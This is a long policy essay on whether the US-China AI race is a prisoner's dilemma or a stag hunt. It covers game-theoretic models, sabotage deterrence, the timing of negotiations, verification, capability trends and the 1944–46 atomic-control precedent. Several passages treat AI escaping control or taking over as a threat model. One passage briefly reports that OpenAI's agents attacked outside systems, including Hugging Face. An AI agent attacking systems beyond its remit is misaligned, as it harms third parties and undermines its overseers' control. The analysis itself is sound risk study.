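Whether the AI race resembles a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends mostly on how likely the winner is to lose control of its AI, and how bad that would be. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* has the simplest version of this argument. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. A state that builds it and keeps control gains W, and its rival loses the same amount. With probability q, the builder loses control and both sides lose D. A state that races against a rival who has paused therefore expects (1 − q)W − qD. Once this is negative, the game is a stag hunt, and the switch happens at:

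q = W / (W + D)

If losing control is as bad as winning is good, restraint becomes attractive only when the chance of losing control is above 50%. That threshold falls to 10% if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post's author, who teaches philosophy, concludes that an agreement is feasible in the game-theoretic sense for anyone who holds views like these, and notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the danger at 10% or more.

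Near the threshold, however, each state has to be almost certain that its rival will also show restraint. With the same payoffs, restraint is worthwhile when the chance that the rival also restrains is at least (1 − q)W / qD. The table assumes that losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good.

| Chance that the winner loses control | Type of game | Confidence in the rival needed for restraint |
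|---|---|---|
| 5% | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 12% | Stag hunt | 81% |
| 15% | Stag hunt | 63% |
| 20% | Stag hunt | 44% |
| 30% | Stag hunt | 26% |

According to the post, a greater fear of defeat can't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does mean a state must be more confident that its rival will cooperate before cooperating itself. If defeat were five times as bad as victory is good, a state that saw a 20% chance of losing control would have to be 71% sure, up from 44%.

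Leaders may also weigh the risks and benefits differently from the people they govern. One reader replied to the post that superintelligence could let a person in power live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Such a person might accept risks that most citizens would refuse.

By contrast, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a state's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula leaves out catastrophe, so the conclusion that a state can only lose by pausing alone follows largely from the paper's assumptions.

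Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, allow for both games. Two countries choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one. The first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military work, gets A, and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. Let x be the chance that a country at the normal pace still beats one that accelerates. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when:

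(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%, accelerating alone is worth an extra 16. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 16 and resembles a stag hunt if c is higher. Mutual acceleration is stable in both cases, partly because c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country that joins a race doesn't add to the danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the countries might choose differently if two racers were more dangerous than one.

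The paper also models a longer race, in which AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round and the game ends when it does. Until then, the countries earn ordinary profits from AI. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, these profits matter more than the final prize, and the threat of endless racing can keep both countries at the normal pace. But this works only if they earn more in the meantime when both hold back than when both accelerate. That condition is hard to meet while better models bring in more money.

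*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds a leader and a laggard. In its model, a state can pause or race, and a state that races and wins runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. One case is a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched states, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The paper's formulas imply that both states race if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause only if the other does. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. When the winner's advantage is only 70% as large, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

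A lead changes this. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both raced or both paused, and that catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good. The leader would pause even if the laggard raced, but the laggard would race because its best chance of winning is to race while the leader pauses. The laggard would pause too only if catastrophe were at least about 3.6 times as bad as victory is good. This is awkward for a strategy of using export controls to keep China well behind and then inviting it to slow down.

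States also give up too little by pausing in this model. When both pause, one of them still wins and builds superintelligence with no risk, whereas a real moratorium would delay superintelligence, perhaps for decades. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes founded since 2023. (Two of the seven work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025.) But most of this evidence is about researchers, the public and the Biden administration, and an agreement would depend on what Trump and Xi believe.

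### Speed, safety and hidden progress

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built one of the first models of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each team chooses how careful to be, and less careful teams are more likely to win. The winner's precautions then determine the chance of a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can take only so many precautions before the runner-up finds it worthwhile to skip precautions and overtake. Suppose that full precautions would set a team back by 1 unit of progress, that the leader is 0.2 units ahead and that losers get nothing. The leader can then take only a fifth of the full precautions, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If losers still got 60% of the prize, the leader could take half of them.

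Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024) modelled states that are unsure of each other's capabilities. Roussel and colleagues cite both models for the finding that states are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level. More competitors seem to make the problem worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, an industry split among more firms puts more of its resources into speed.

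Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's progress. This is weaker evidence against inspections than it seems, because the teams in their model choose only once. They can use the information to decide how many precautions to skip, but they can't react to it afterwards.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms run a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Firms gain from their own progress at a rate α and lose from their rival's at a rate β, and safety research moves at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. The result depends on two levels of risk:

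(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and slowing down are both stable, and both firms would prefer the slowdown. Above 1, racing all the time is no longer stable, because even a leader whose rival never slows down does better by waiting for a while.

In the middle range of risk, a firm can be trapped in a race it would like to leave. At a risk of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a leader facing a rival determined to race earns 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by continuing to race. That 1.5% difference is enough to keep both firms racing. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

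Fudenberg and Koh then let the firms hide their newest models for a while before releasing them. In the middle range, restraint survives only if this delay is short, because a longer delay lets a firm build a lead before its rival notices. With the same figures and a constant risk, their formula implies that restraint can survive a delay about seven times as long when the risk is 0.9 as when it is 0.6. Above the upper threshold, restraint survives any delay. So knowing more about a rival is useful when a firm can respond to what it learns. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies that care only about profit, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

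People who play simplified races seem to find it hard to accept staying behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which players chose between safe and unsafe development, with a different maximum risk in each of three treatments. It concludes that falling behind drove players to unsafe choices. A laboratory game has small stakes, and governments may be more careful than its players, but Roussel and colleagues found the same problem with laggards.

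### The argument that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman argue against people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. They say these people must believe that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that rival governments are rational and understand this. They argue that if both beliefs are true, racing would be extremely dangerous.

A rival who saw a decisive American advantage coming would have good reason to attack first. It might hit data centres or chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping that Washington wouldn't respond to a limited strike with nuclear ones. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States could avoid this:

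- Its rivals might not understand what was at stake, but then it would have nobody to race against.
- It might keep the project secret, but the project would use too much power and too many chips to hide.
- Its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but the race would then be so close that nobody had time for safety.

Spying doesn't solve the problem either. If the rival can steal the research, the American lead disappears, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

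The next danger is loss of control. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal threat to its owners if it escaped. A lead is most likely to be decisive if AI improves extremely fast, which is when engineers would have the least time to learn how to control it. Finally, whoever did control such a system would have as great an advantage over other Americans as over China, and might use it to end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

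One paper concludes that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. In its example, each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table reverses these last two payoffs if read in the usual order.) With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it is at least 11% sure that its rival will too. The threshold is this low because mutual cooperation is worth 10. If it were worth 3, the state would have to be 50% sure.

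Another of their examples shows why a government might build superintelligence even though it feared the result. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if Washington holds back. Washington considers these outcomes equally bad, so it will go ahead. An agreement with enough inspection to bring the 20% below 10% would reverse the decision, even if some chance of cheating remained.

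The argument works well against someone who holds both beliefs, but many officials who want to stay ahead of China don't expect superintelligence or a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman agree that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing for superintelligence. They also suggest that an agreement would need little enforcement, because no rational state would want to break it. But they assume that governments are rational only for the sake of argument, because their opponents do. They can use that assumption to refute those opponents, but it doesn't show whether real governments would keep an agreement.

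Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, warn of three risks: losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. The first is easy to overlook because Americans who favour a race tend to assume that their country will win, though at most one country can. They add that a race could turn a crisis in Taiwan into a war, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. On loss of control, they worry that the least careful developer will decide the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

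Rendall and colleagues also respond to Aschenbrenner, who thought the United States should race to build a lead and then use some of it to work on safety. This plan works only if China lets the United States win the race without starting a war, and then accepts American terms. It also requires an American government that wants to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

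### Threatening sabotage instead

If a decisive advantage makes later punishment impossible, a state could try to punish its rival earlier. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a name modelled on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* argues that a state that rushes to build superintelligence endangers everyone if it loses control, and threatens its rivals' survival if it keeps control. Either way, the rivals have a motive to sabotage the project, by secretly corrupting its training runs or even destroying data centres. If every state expects sabotage, none will dare to try for dominance.

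In the repeated prisoner's dilemma above, sabotage would lower d, the chance that a cheater gets a decisive advantage. If the threat of sabotage cut d from a half to a quarter, sufficiently patient governments could keep an agreement that had been hopeless before. Deterrence and an agreement could therefore support each other. Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals that would use the threat of sabotage to sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

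The threat works only if a state can carry it out in time. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, says the threat isn't credible, because neither country can make the necessary strikes without nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough and think an open attack on a nuclear power is unlikely. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

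IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how the side that was ahead in an intelligence explosion could use its lead to interfere with its rivals' projects. A government that waited for clear evidence might therefore no longer be able to act, but it might start a war over an ordinary data centre if it acted on weak evidence.

It is also unclear whether the threat would deter anyone. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a single choice and finds that the two states sabotage each other, although both economies would grow faster if they cooperated. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of a first strike makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes dangers that grow over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

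The result for repeated rounds is consistent with the earlier arithmetic because repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. In a model that includes sabotage, states also have more ways to hurt each other between rounds.

### Role-playing the race

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, players play governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws on facilitators' observations of 43 games over four years. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble maintaining them. Katzke and Futerman report that the runners-up in the AI race regularly went to war. A state that had fallen behind was likely to feel justified in attacking, since no treaty protected its independence once a rival deployed a transformative AI.

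The games can't show that real agreements would break down in the same way, because the designers decided how fast AI improves, how much a lead is worth and how well an attack works, and experts disagree about all three. If the rules make the runner-up lose everything when the leader finishes, players will attack, and another 43 games under the same rules would produce much the same result. The players also know that the game will be over by the evening and that nobody they represent will die in the war, and they may find fighting a war more interesting than negotiating about inspections.

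Exercises are more useful for finding gaps in a plan than for estimating how likely a war is. A team of officials might discover, for example, that its proposed pause had no rule for a half-finished training run, or that nobody had decided who could tell Beijing about an accident. They could fix both problems without such an estimate.

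## The case for engaging early and the case for waiting

Officials who find gaps like these need time to fill them, which is one reason to start before an agreement is urgent. But starting early also has drawbacks, and people who want the United States and China to talk disagree about when they should start. They give four main answers.

The first is to approach the rival before the dangerous capability exists. Yudkowsky and Soares more or less have to hold this view, since they think nobody would survive superintelligence long enough to negotiate about it. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post written before Xi's visit to the United States in September 2026, calls for a deal before AI systems can improve themselves. Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, gave similar advice about the atomic bomb in 1945, when the Soviet Union didn't have one.

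Chatham House expects durable governance only after a crisis. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to get well ahead and negotiate from that position, and Anthropic's talk of a "commanding lead" suggests a similar view. Others would wait until inspectors can check compliance. Wagman comes close to this, because he thinks restraint makes sense only for a state that is confident its rival is constrained too.

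People can combine these answers. Amodei wants talks with China now, but he also wants export controls that keep China behind while the talks go on.

### What gets harder with time

The most obvious obstacle that grows with delay is the money companies have invested. Continuations proposes that the United States and China cap how many gigawatts of data centres they add. If they agree before a company builds a site, the company only has to drop a plan, but if they agree afterwards, its lenders and shareholders lose money and will lobby against the cap. The post accepts that a slowdown would probably trigger a fall in the stock market, but argues that a fall now would be better than one after companies have borrowed much more.

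Military plans have a similar effect. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. If Congress had funded it, the programme would by now have contractors and generals with reasons to oppose a limit.

Much of this hardening had already happened by late 2026, so the argument now applies best to things nobody has built yet. One example is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors with little human involvement. In November, Amodei proposed speed limits in American law to prevent it.

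Early on, states may also be unsure who will win, and this can make even-handed rules acceptable. Suppose a rule requires whichever state is ahead in five years to share its safety methods. It would cost the leader 4 and benefit the other state 6. A state that thinks it has an even chance of leading expects to gain 1 from the rule:

(0.5 × 6) − (0.5 × 4) = 1

If it later becomes 90% sure that it will lead, it expects to lose 3 under the same rule and will reject it. It will reject the rule whenever it is more than 60% sure that it will lead.

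This works only if the governments themselves are unsure of the outcome, which they may not be even when it is hard to predict. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's assurance that the United States leads China "and all others, and will continue to do so". If Xi is just as confident that China will overtake the United States, both will reject the rule, although at least one of them is wrong.

Some limits are also easier to check before a technology is finished. The superpowers could observe test flights of missiles with multiple warheads, but they couldn't count the warheads inside a deployed missile. Similarly, satellites can detect a gigawatt data centre and its heat, but not a trained model, which a thief could carry away on a few drives. A ban on building the largest data centres is therefore easier to police than a ban on using the models trained there. This advantage shrinks if developers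 can train the same models across many small sites.

Finally, trust and inspection tools take time to develop. Engineers have to test an inspection method and find out how someone would cheat it. But relations can also get worse in the years before a negotiation. In a 2026 letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a policy adviser objects that Amodei calls China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" and then expects it to negotiate. The letter cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat, though the writer admits that the study did not cover leaders.

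### What is hard to know early

The main difficulty with acting early is part of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change its course, but they can't foresee its harms well enough to know what to change. By the time the harms are obvious, the technology has become part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive.

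In March 2023, an open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much, and compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Advocates of early engagement can reply that the six months would still have been useful for diplomacy, since officials don't need a dangerous model to set up a hotline or work out how to inspect a data centre.

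The objection is stronger against early limits, because whoever drafts them has to define what they cover. A natural choice in 2023 was the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 in 2023 and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025. Yet Kimi scores 145 on Epoch's index of capabilities, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. A treaty that used the European threshold would have covered GPT-4 but missed Kimi, the more capable model.

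Leaders also pay little attention to a danger that hasn't appeared. If they send junior officials with no authority to an early meeting, it will probably produce nothing, and sceptics will then cite it as a failed attempt.

Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. He didn't conclude that societies should wait. For AI diplomacy, his advice favours starting early with flexible arrangements and being slower to write exact limits into a treaty.

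### Waiting for a fright

People who expect cooperation only after a crisis believe that governments can be moved by fear when arguments haven't persuaded them. The events of September 2026 were a partial test of this. OpenAI's agents had recently attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI could cause human extinction and that the leading laboratories weren't acting responsibly. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces his post, which had 172 million views. Amodei called for slower development a few days later.

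Amodei later praised the White House for steps it took that month towards an incident hotline with China, but Trump continued to reject a pause. The scare seems to have drawn a lot of attention and, at most, helped advance a modest measure.

Chatham House could answer that the incident wasn't bad enough, since nobody was hurt and the damage was small. That may be true, but waiting works only if the event is bad enough to move both governments and mild enough that they can still respond, and nobody can control how bad it will be. If Amodei is right about how soon a similar swarm could do catastrophic damage, there may be few useful warnings between an incident governments can ignore and one they can't contain.

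A crisis might also divide the two countries. If an American AI system damaged Chinese banks, Beijing might suspect an attack. Even if it accepted that the damage was accidental, it might conclude that only the Americans needed restraining. Public fear also fades, perhaps before anyone can draft an agreement. So even someone who thinks a crisis has to come first should want the preparatory work to start now.

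### Waiting for a lead

The case for getting ahead first is that a stronger country gets better terms. Finke (2026) makes a version of this argument in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of how states should decide when to relax a limit on AI. He finds a tension between conditions that track the danger and conditions that are easy to check. He thinks a country with a larger lead could insist more on conditions that track the danger, provided it cares most about reducing the risk.

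But advocates of this approach tend to overlook the commitment problem that comes with a lead. As Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), a state that expects to grow stronger can't credibly promise to honour today's terms, because it will be able to demand better ones later, and the other side knows this.

Suppose an agreement is worth 10 a year, which two equally strong states split evenly. Both know that in three years one of them will be strong enough to demand 8 of the 10. It promises never to do so, but after three years nothing will stop it from threatening to leave. Over ten years the weaker state therefore expects 29 instead of the promised 50:

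(3 × 5) + (7 × 2) = 29

If the weaker state could stay level by racing now, and racing left each state with 4 a year, it would get 40, so it races. The stronger state also gets 40, although each would have received 50 if the stronger state could have made a promise that the weaker one could believe.

Good intentions don't solve this, because a later president would face the same temptation, but a smaller shift in power helps. In this example, the weaker state would sign if it expected to get at least 3.6 a year after the first three years. An agreement that stops the leader from pulling further ahead, such as a cap on new data centres, therefore makes its own promises easier to believe, while one that only restricts how the leader uses a growing lead does not.

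Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. The commitment problem suggests that China would react while it still had some chance of preventing that advantage. Rendall and colleagues point out that writers since Thucydides have seen uneven growth in power as a cause of war. A large but steady lead would be less dangerous in this respect than a small one that was growing quickly.

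States could also try to bind themselves. Finke describes proposals in which signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can stop development by withholding them. He doesn't count on such an arrangement, and without one he expects a great power to comply mainly to protect its reputation. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments, but states need to trust each other's promises before anyone builds such a system.

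### How far behind is China?

To apply this to the United States and China, we need to know how large the gap between them is and whether it is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have matched them an average of seven months later, with a range of four to 14 months.

That estimate rests on models released up to the end of 2025. According to a more recent figure from Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap may have narrowed, but the figure compares open and closed models, not countries.

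Other sources disagree even about whether the gap between US and Chinese models is narrowing or widening. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index says that the performance gap has "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference at about 3%, the lowest on record. By contrast, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports in November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, problems with chips and a crackdown on distillation.

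Some of this disagreement comes from measuring leads in different units. A lead that looks trivial as a percentage can still take months to close. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-5 scores only about 2% higher than its earlier model o3, but it came out almost four months later.

For the commitment problem, the direction in which the lead is expected to change matters more than its size. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a study suggesting that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. Suppose that every American laboratory got this speed-up and no Chinese laboratory did. After three years, the seven-month American lead would have grown to 43 months of progress at the old pace. If Beijing expected this, it would have good reason to doubt that Washington would keep to any terms it offered today.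 If China is catching up instead, Washington has to worry about whether Beijing will keep its promises. An agreement is probably easiest when neither side expects the gap to change much.

The size of the gap is also a poor guide to what the United States would lose by slowing down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the right question is what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. It separates the capabilities that China builds with its own chips, talent and data from those it gets from the United States, for example through smuggled chips, distillation or espionage.

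Suppose China is seven months behind and the United States stops for a year. If all of China's progress is its own, it catches up in seven months and then takes the lead. If half of it comes from copying new American models through distillation, China makes only six months of progress during the year and is still a month behind. So a crackdown on distillation could let the United States pause with less risk to its lead, but it could also make Beijing more suspicious of an American offer to pause.

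### Waiting for verification

Waiting for reliable inspections is appealing because most of the harm a failed attempt could do would come from a sham agreement. But waiting assumes that governments will pay for inspection tools before they start negotiating, which is unlikely. Engineers also need negotiators to tell them what to check, since counting chips in a building is a very different job from finding out what a model can do.

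Not every limit needs new verification tools. Continuations argues that nuclear inspection methods would carry over fairly well to a cap on data centres. Each country would declare its largest sites, inspectors would visit them, and an agency would keep accounts of advanced chips. The post presents this as good enough for a coarse limit, which would delay recursive self-improvement but not rule it out. Waiting for better tools makes more sense for finer limits, such as a ban on certain kinds of research, but the lack of those tools is no reason to delay talks.

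### A three-year negotiation

AI could become much more capable while governments negotiate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures progress with time horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours.

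Suppose that talks between the United States and China take three years, which is not unusual for an arms control treaty. If the trend continued, horizons would double ten times before anyone signed:

36 ÷ 3.6 = 10, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024

A horizon of 27 hours would grow to more than 27,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work by one person.

Small changes in the doubling time make a big difference over ten doublings. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. The table varies the doubling time by 10% in each direction, and also includes the seven-month doubling time that METR (2026) gives for its original data from 2019 to 2025.

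| Doubling time | Growth over three years | Horizon at the end, starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 months | about 2,200 times | 30 years of work |
| 3.6 months | about 1,000 times | 14 years of work |
| 4 months | about 550 times | 7 years of work |
| 7 months | about 35 times | 6 months of work |

This doesn't mean that AI would become 1,000 times as capable or as dangerous. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for them than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Progress is also uneven. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

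In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold error would set the trend back by only about five doublings, or 18 months. But Naam finds that the error is growing, so progress on real work is also slower than the chart implies.

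Even at the older, slower rate, a fixed threshold would probably be out of date before the talks ended. If negotiators began by proposing to ban models with a horizon above 40 hours, public models would pass that line in about two months on the current trend. If they allowed for growth and chose 27,000 hours, the ban would restrict nobody until about the day they signed it, and the danger they feared might already have arrived by then.

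Finke notes that a fixed limit on computing power would also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount. GPT-4 and Kimi K2 Thinking came out 32 months apart, so the European threshold became outdated in less time than this negotiation would take.

The obvious remedy is an agreement that its parties can update. Finke recommends that states cap the computing power used to train AI for a fixed first period and set up a new organisation at the start. At the end of the period, the organisation would specify the conditions for developing AI safely, and states would raise the cap in steps as developers met them. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest-built frontier data centre took to construct.

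The updates would have to be frequent. Parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty meet to review it every five years. At METR's rate, horizons would grow about 100,000-fold between those meetings, and about tenfold between annual ones. National legislatures could hardly ratify a change every few months, so governments would have to let a technical body adjust the numbers. They would give up some control by doing so, and Finke warns that states may refuse to join, or may cheat, if they have to give up too much.

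Each update also reopens the commitment problem, because a state that has become stronger since the last one can ask for better terms. If the parties can't agree and the old limit stays in force, the state that is behind can block any increase. If the limit expires instead, a state confident of winning can wait, and its companies can prepare for the limit to end.

Washington and Beijing could probably agree on that rule more easily while neither knows which side it will favour. They could leave the numbers blank until the last weeks of the talks, when they would know much more about the models they were limiting.

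## Atomic energy, 1944 to 1949: an offer made and refused

Governments have faced this choice about timing before. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Britain and the United States to discuss the control of atomic energy with the Soviet Union before they had built a bomb, but both governments refused. In June 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. By then it had destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs and its relations with the Soviet Union were worsening, and the Soviet Union rejected the proposal.

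### An approach before the bomb

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, and the British government told him about the secret bomb project. He expected other industrial countries to catch up, so he thought an agreement would be worth more than the Allies' lead. In a July 1944 memorandum, quoted in *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950), he warned that any temporary advantage might be "outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security". The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were still fighting Germany together, and he hoped early talks would build enough confidence to help with their other disputes.

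He said little about how control would work. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021), a study of attempts to control the bomb between 1944 and 1951, notes that he left out verification, stages and what to do with existing weapons. By March 1945 he had added that every major technical enterprise, military or industrial, would have to be open to international control. He also wanted a standing committee of experts to adjust the rules as the science advanced, much as Finke recommends for AI.

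Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and left the second meeting thinking he had made an impression. In September the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, and rejected Bohr's proposal. Their record, reproduced in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, describes the proposal as a suggestion to inform "the world", although Bohr had mainly wanted them to talk to their Soviet ally. They also called for enquiries into Bohr's activities, according to Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944).

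The refusal kept less secret than Churchill and Roosevelt hoped. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), Stalin learned of the British research in September 1941, and by September 1943 Roosevelt knew that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. Telling Stalin that the project existed would therefore have revealed very little, while saying nothing let him conclude that his allies were hiding it from him.

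Roosevelt's science advisers were closer to Bohr's view. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, and James Conant advised that same month that other countries could catch up within four years. They recommended sharing the basic science and setting up international inspections. In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944, Atomic Archive), Bush wrote that he was "much disturbed" to learn that Roosevelt had discussed post-war atomic policy with Churchill without American advisers present.

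It is much less clear that Stalin would have responded as Bohr hoped. In November 1945 Soviet officials told Stalin that they had sent a group to Denmark, on the pretext of looking for stolen equipment, to get information about the bomb from Bohr. In their memorandum, published by the Wilson Center (1945), a research institute in Washington, the officials said they had chosen him because he believed in international scientific exchange.

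### Stimson's change of mind

In June 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, recommended that the United States reveal the bomb in a demonstration before observers from other countries. Their report, known as the Franck Report, warned that a surprise attack on Japan would ruin the chances of a later agreement on control. Zaidi and Dafoe list it among several reports in which scientists warned of an arms race, and note that these scientists judged Soviet progress more accurately than General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. The government bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August without a demonstration.

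Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had spent months considering what the United States could get in return for atomic information. In July he was still telling Truman, who had become president in April, to go slowly until Russia became freer, according to a paper published by the State Department. By September he had decided that the United States couldn't use the bomb to bring about political change in Russia and that demanding such change would only cause resentment.

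Stimson (1945) set out his new view in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*. He proposed that the United States stop making and improving bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to do the same. The United States would lock up its existing bombs, and none of the three countries would use one without the consent of the others. He wanted the United States to propose this directly to the Soviet Union, after talking to the British, because he thought the Soviets wouldn't take a proposal from a large conference seriously.

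He weighed two risks in deciding when to approach the Soviet Union. An early approach might help the Soviets get the bomb a little sooner. But if the Americans went on negotiating about other matters with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", they might embitter relations so badly that they could never get the agreement they needed. He thought the second risk was greater. He cared less about whether the Soviets took four years or twenty to build the bomb than about whether they would be willing partners once they had it.

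The memorandum had an obvious flaw, since Stimson offered no way to check that anyone had stopped. It also confused the cabinet, some of whom thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb. Stimson was about to retire, too. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that this may have made it easier for him to support such a bold policy, but it also meant he wouldn't be there to carry it out.

Truman and his Secretary of State, James Byrnes, preferred a plan from Bush that would go through the United Nations, the route Stimson had warned against. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, this spared them from discussing substantive issues with the Soviets straight away. Bush proposed sharing basic science first, then introducing inspections, and finally converting American bombs to peaceful uses. In December Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission to study the problem.

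Nine months passed between Stimson's memorandum and the first detailed American offer. In that time, newspapers revealed a Soviet spy ring, Soviet troops missed a deadline for leaving Iran, and the diplomat George Kennan sent his "Long Telegram" from Moscow, arguing against cooperation. Few of the negotiators in June 1946 trusted the other side as much as they had in September 1945.

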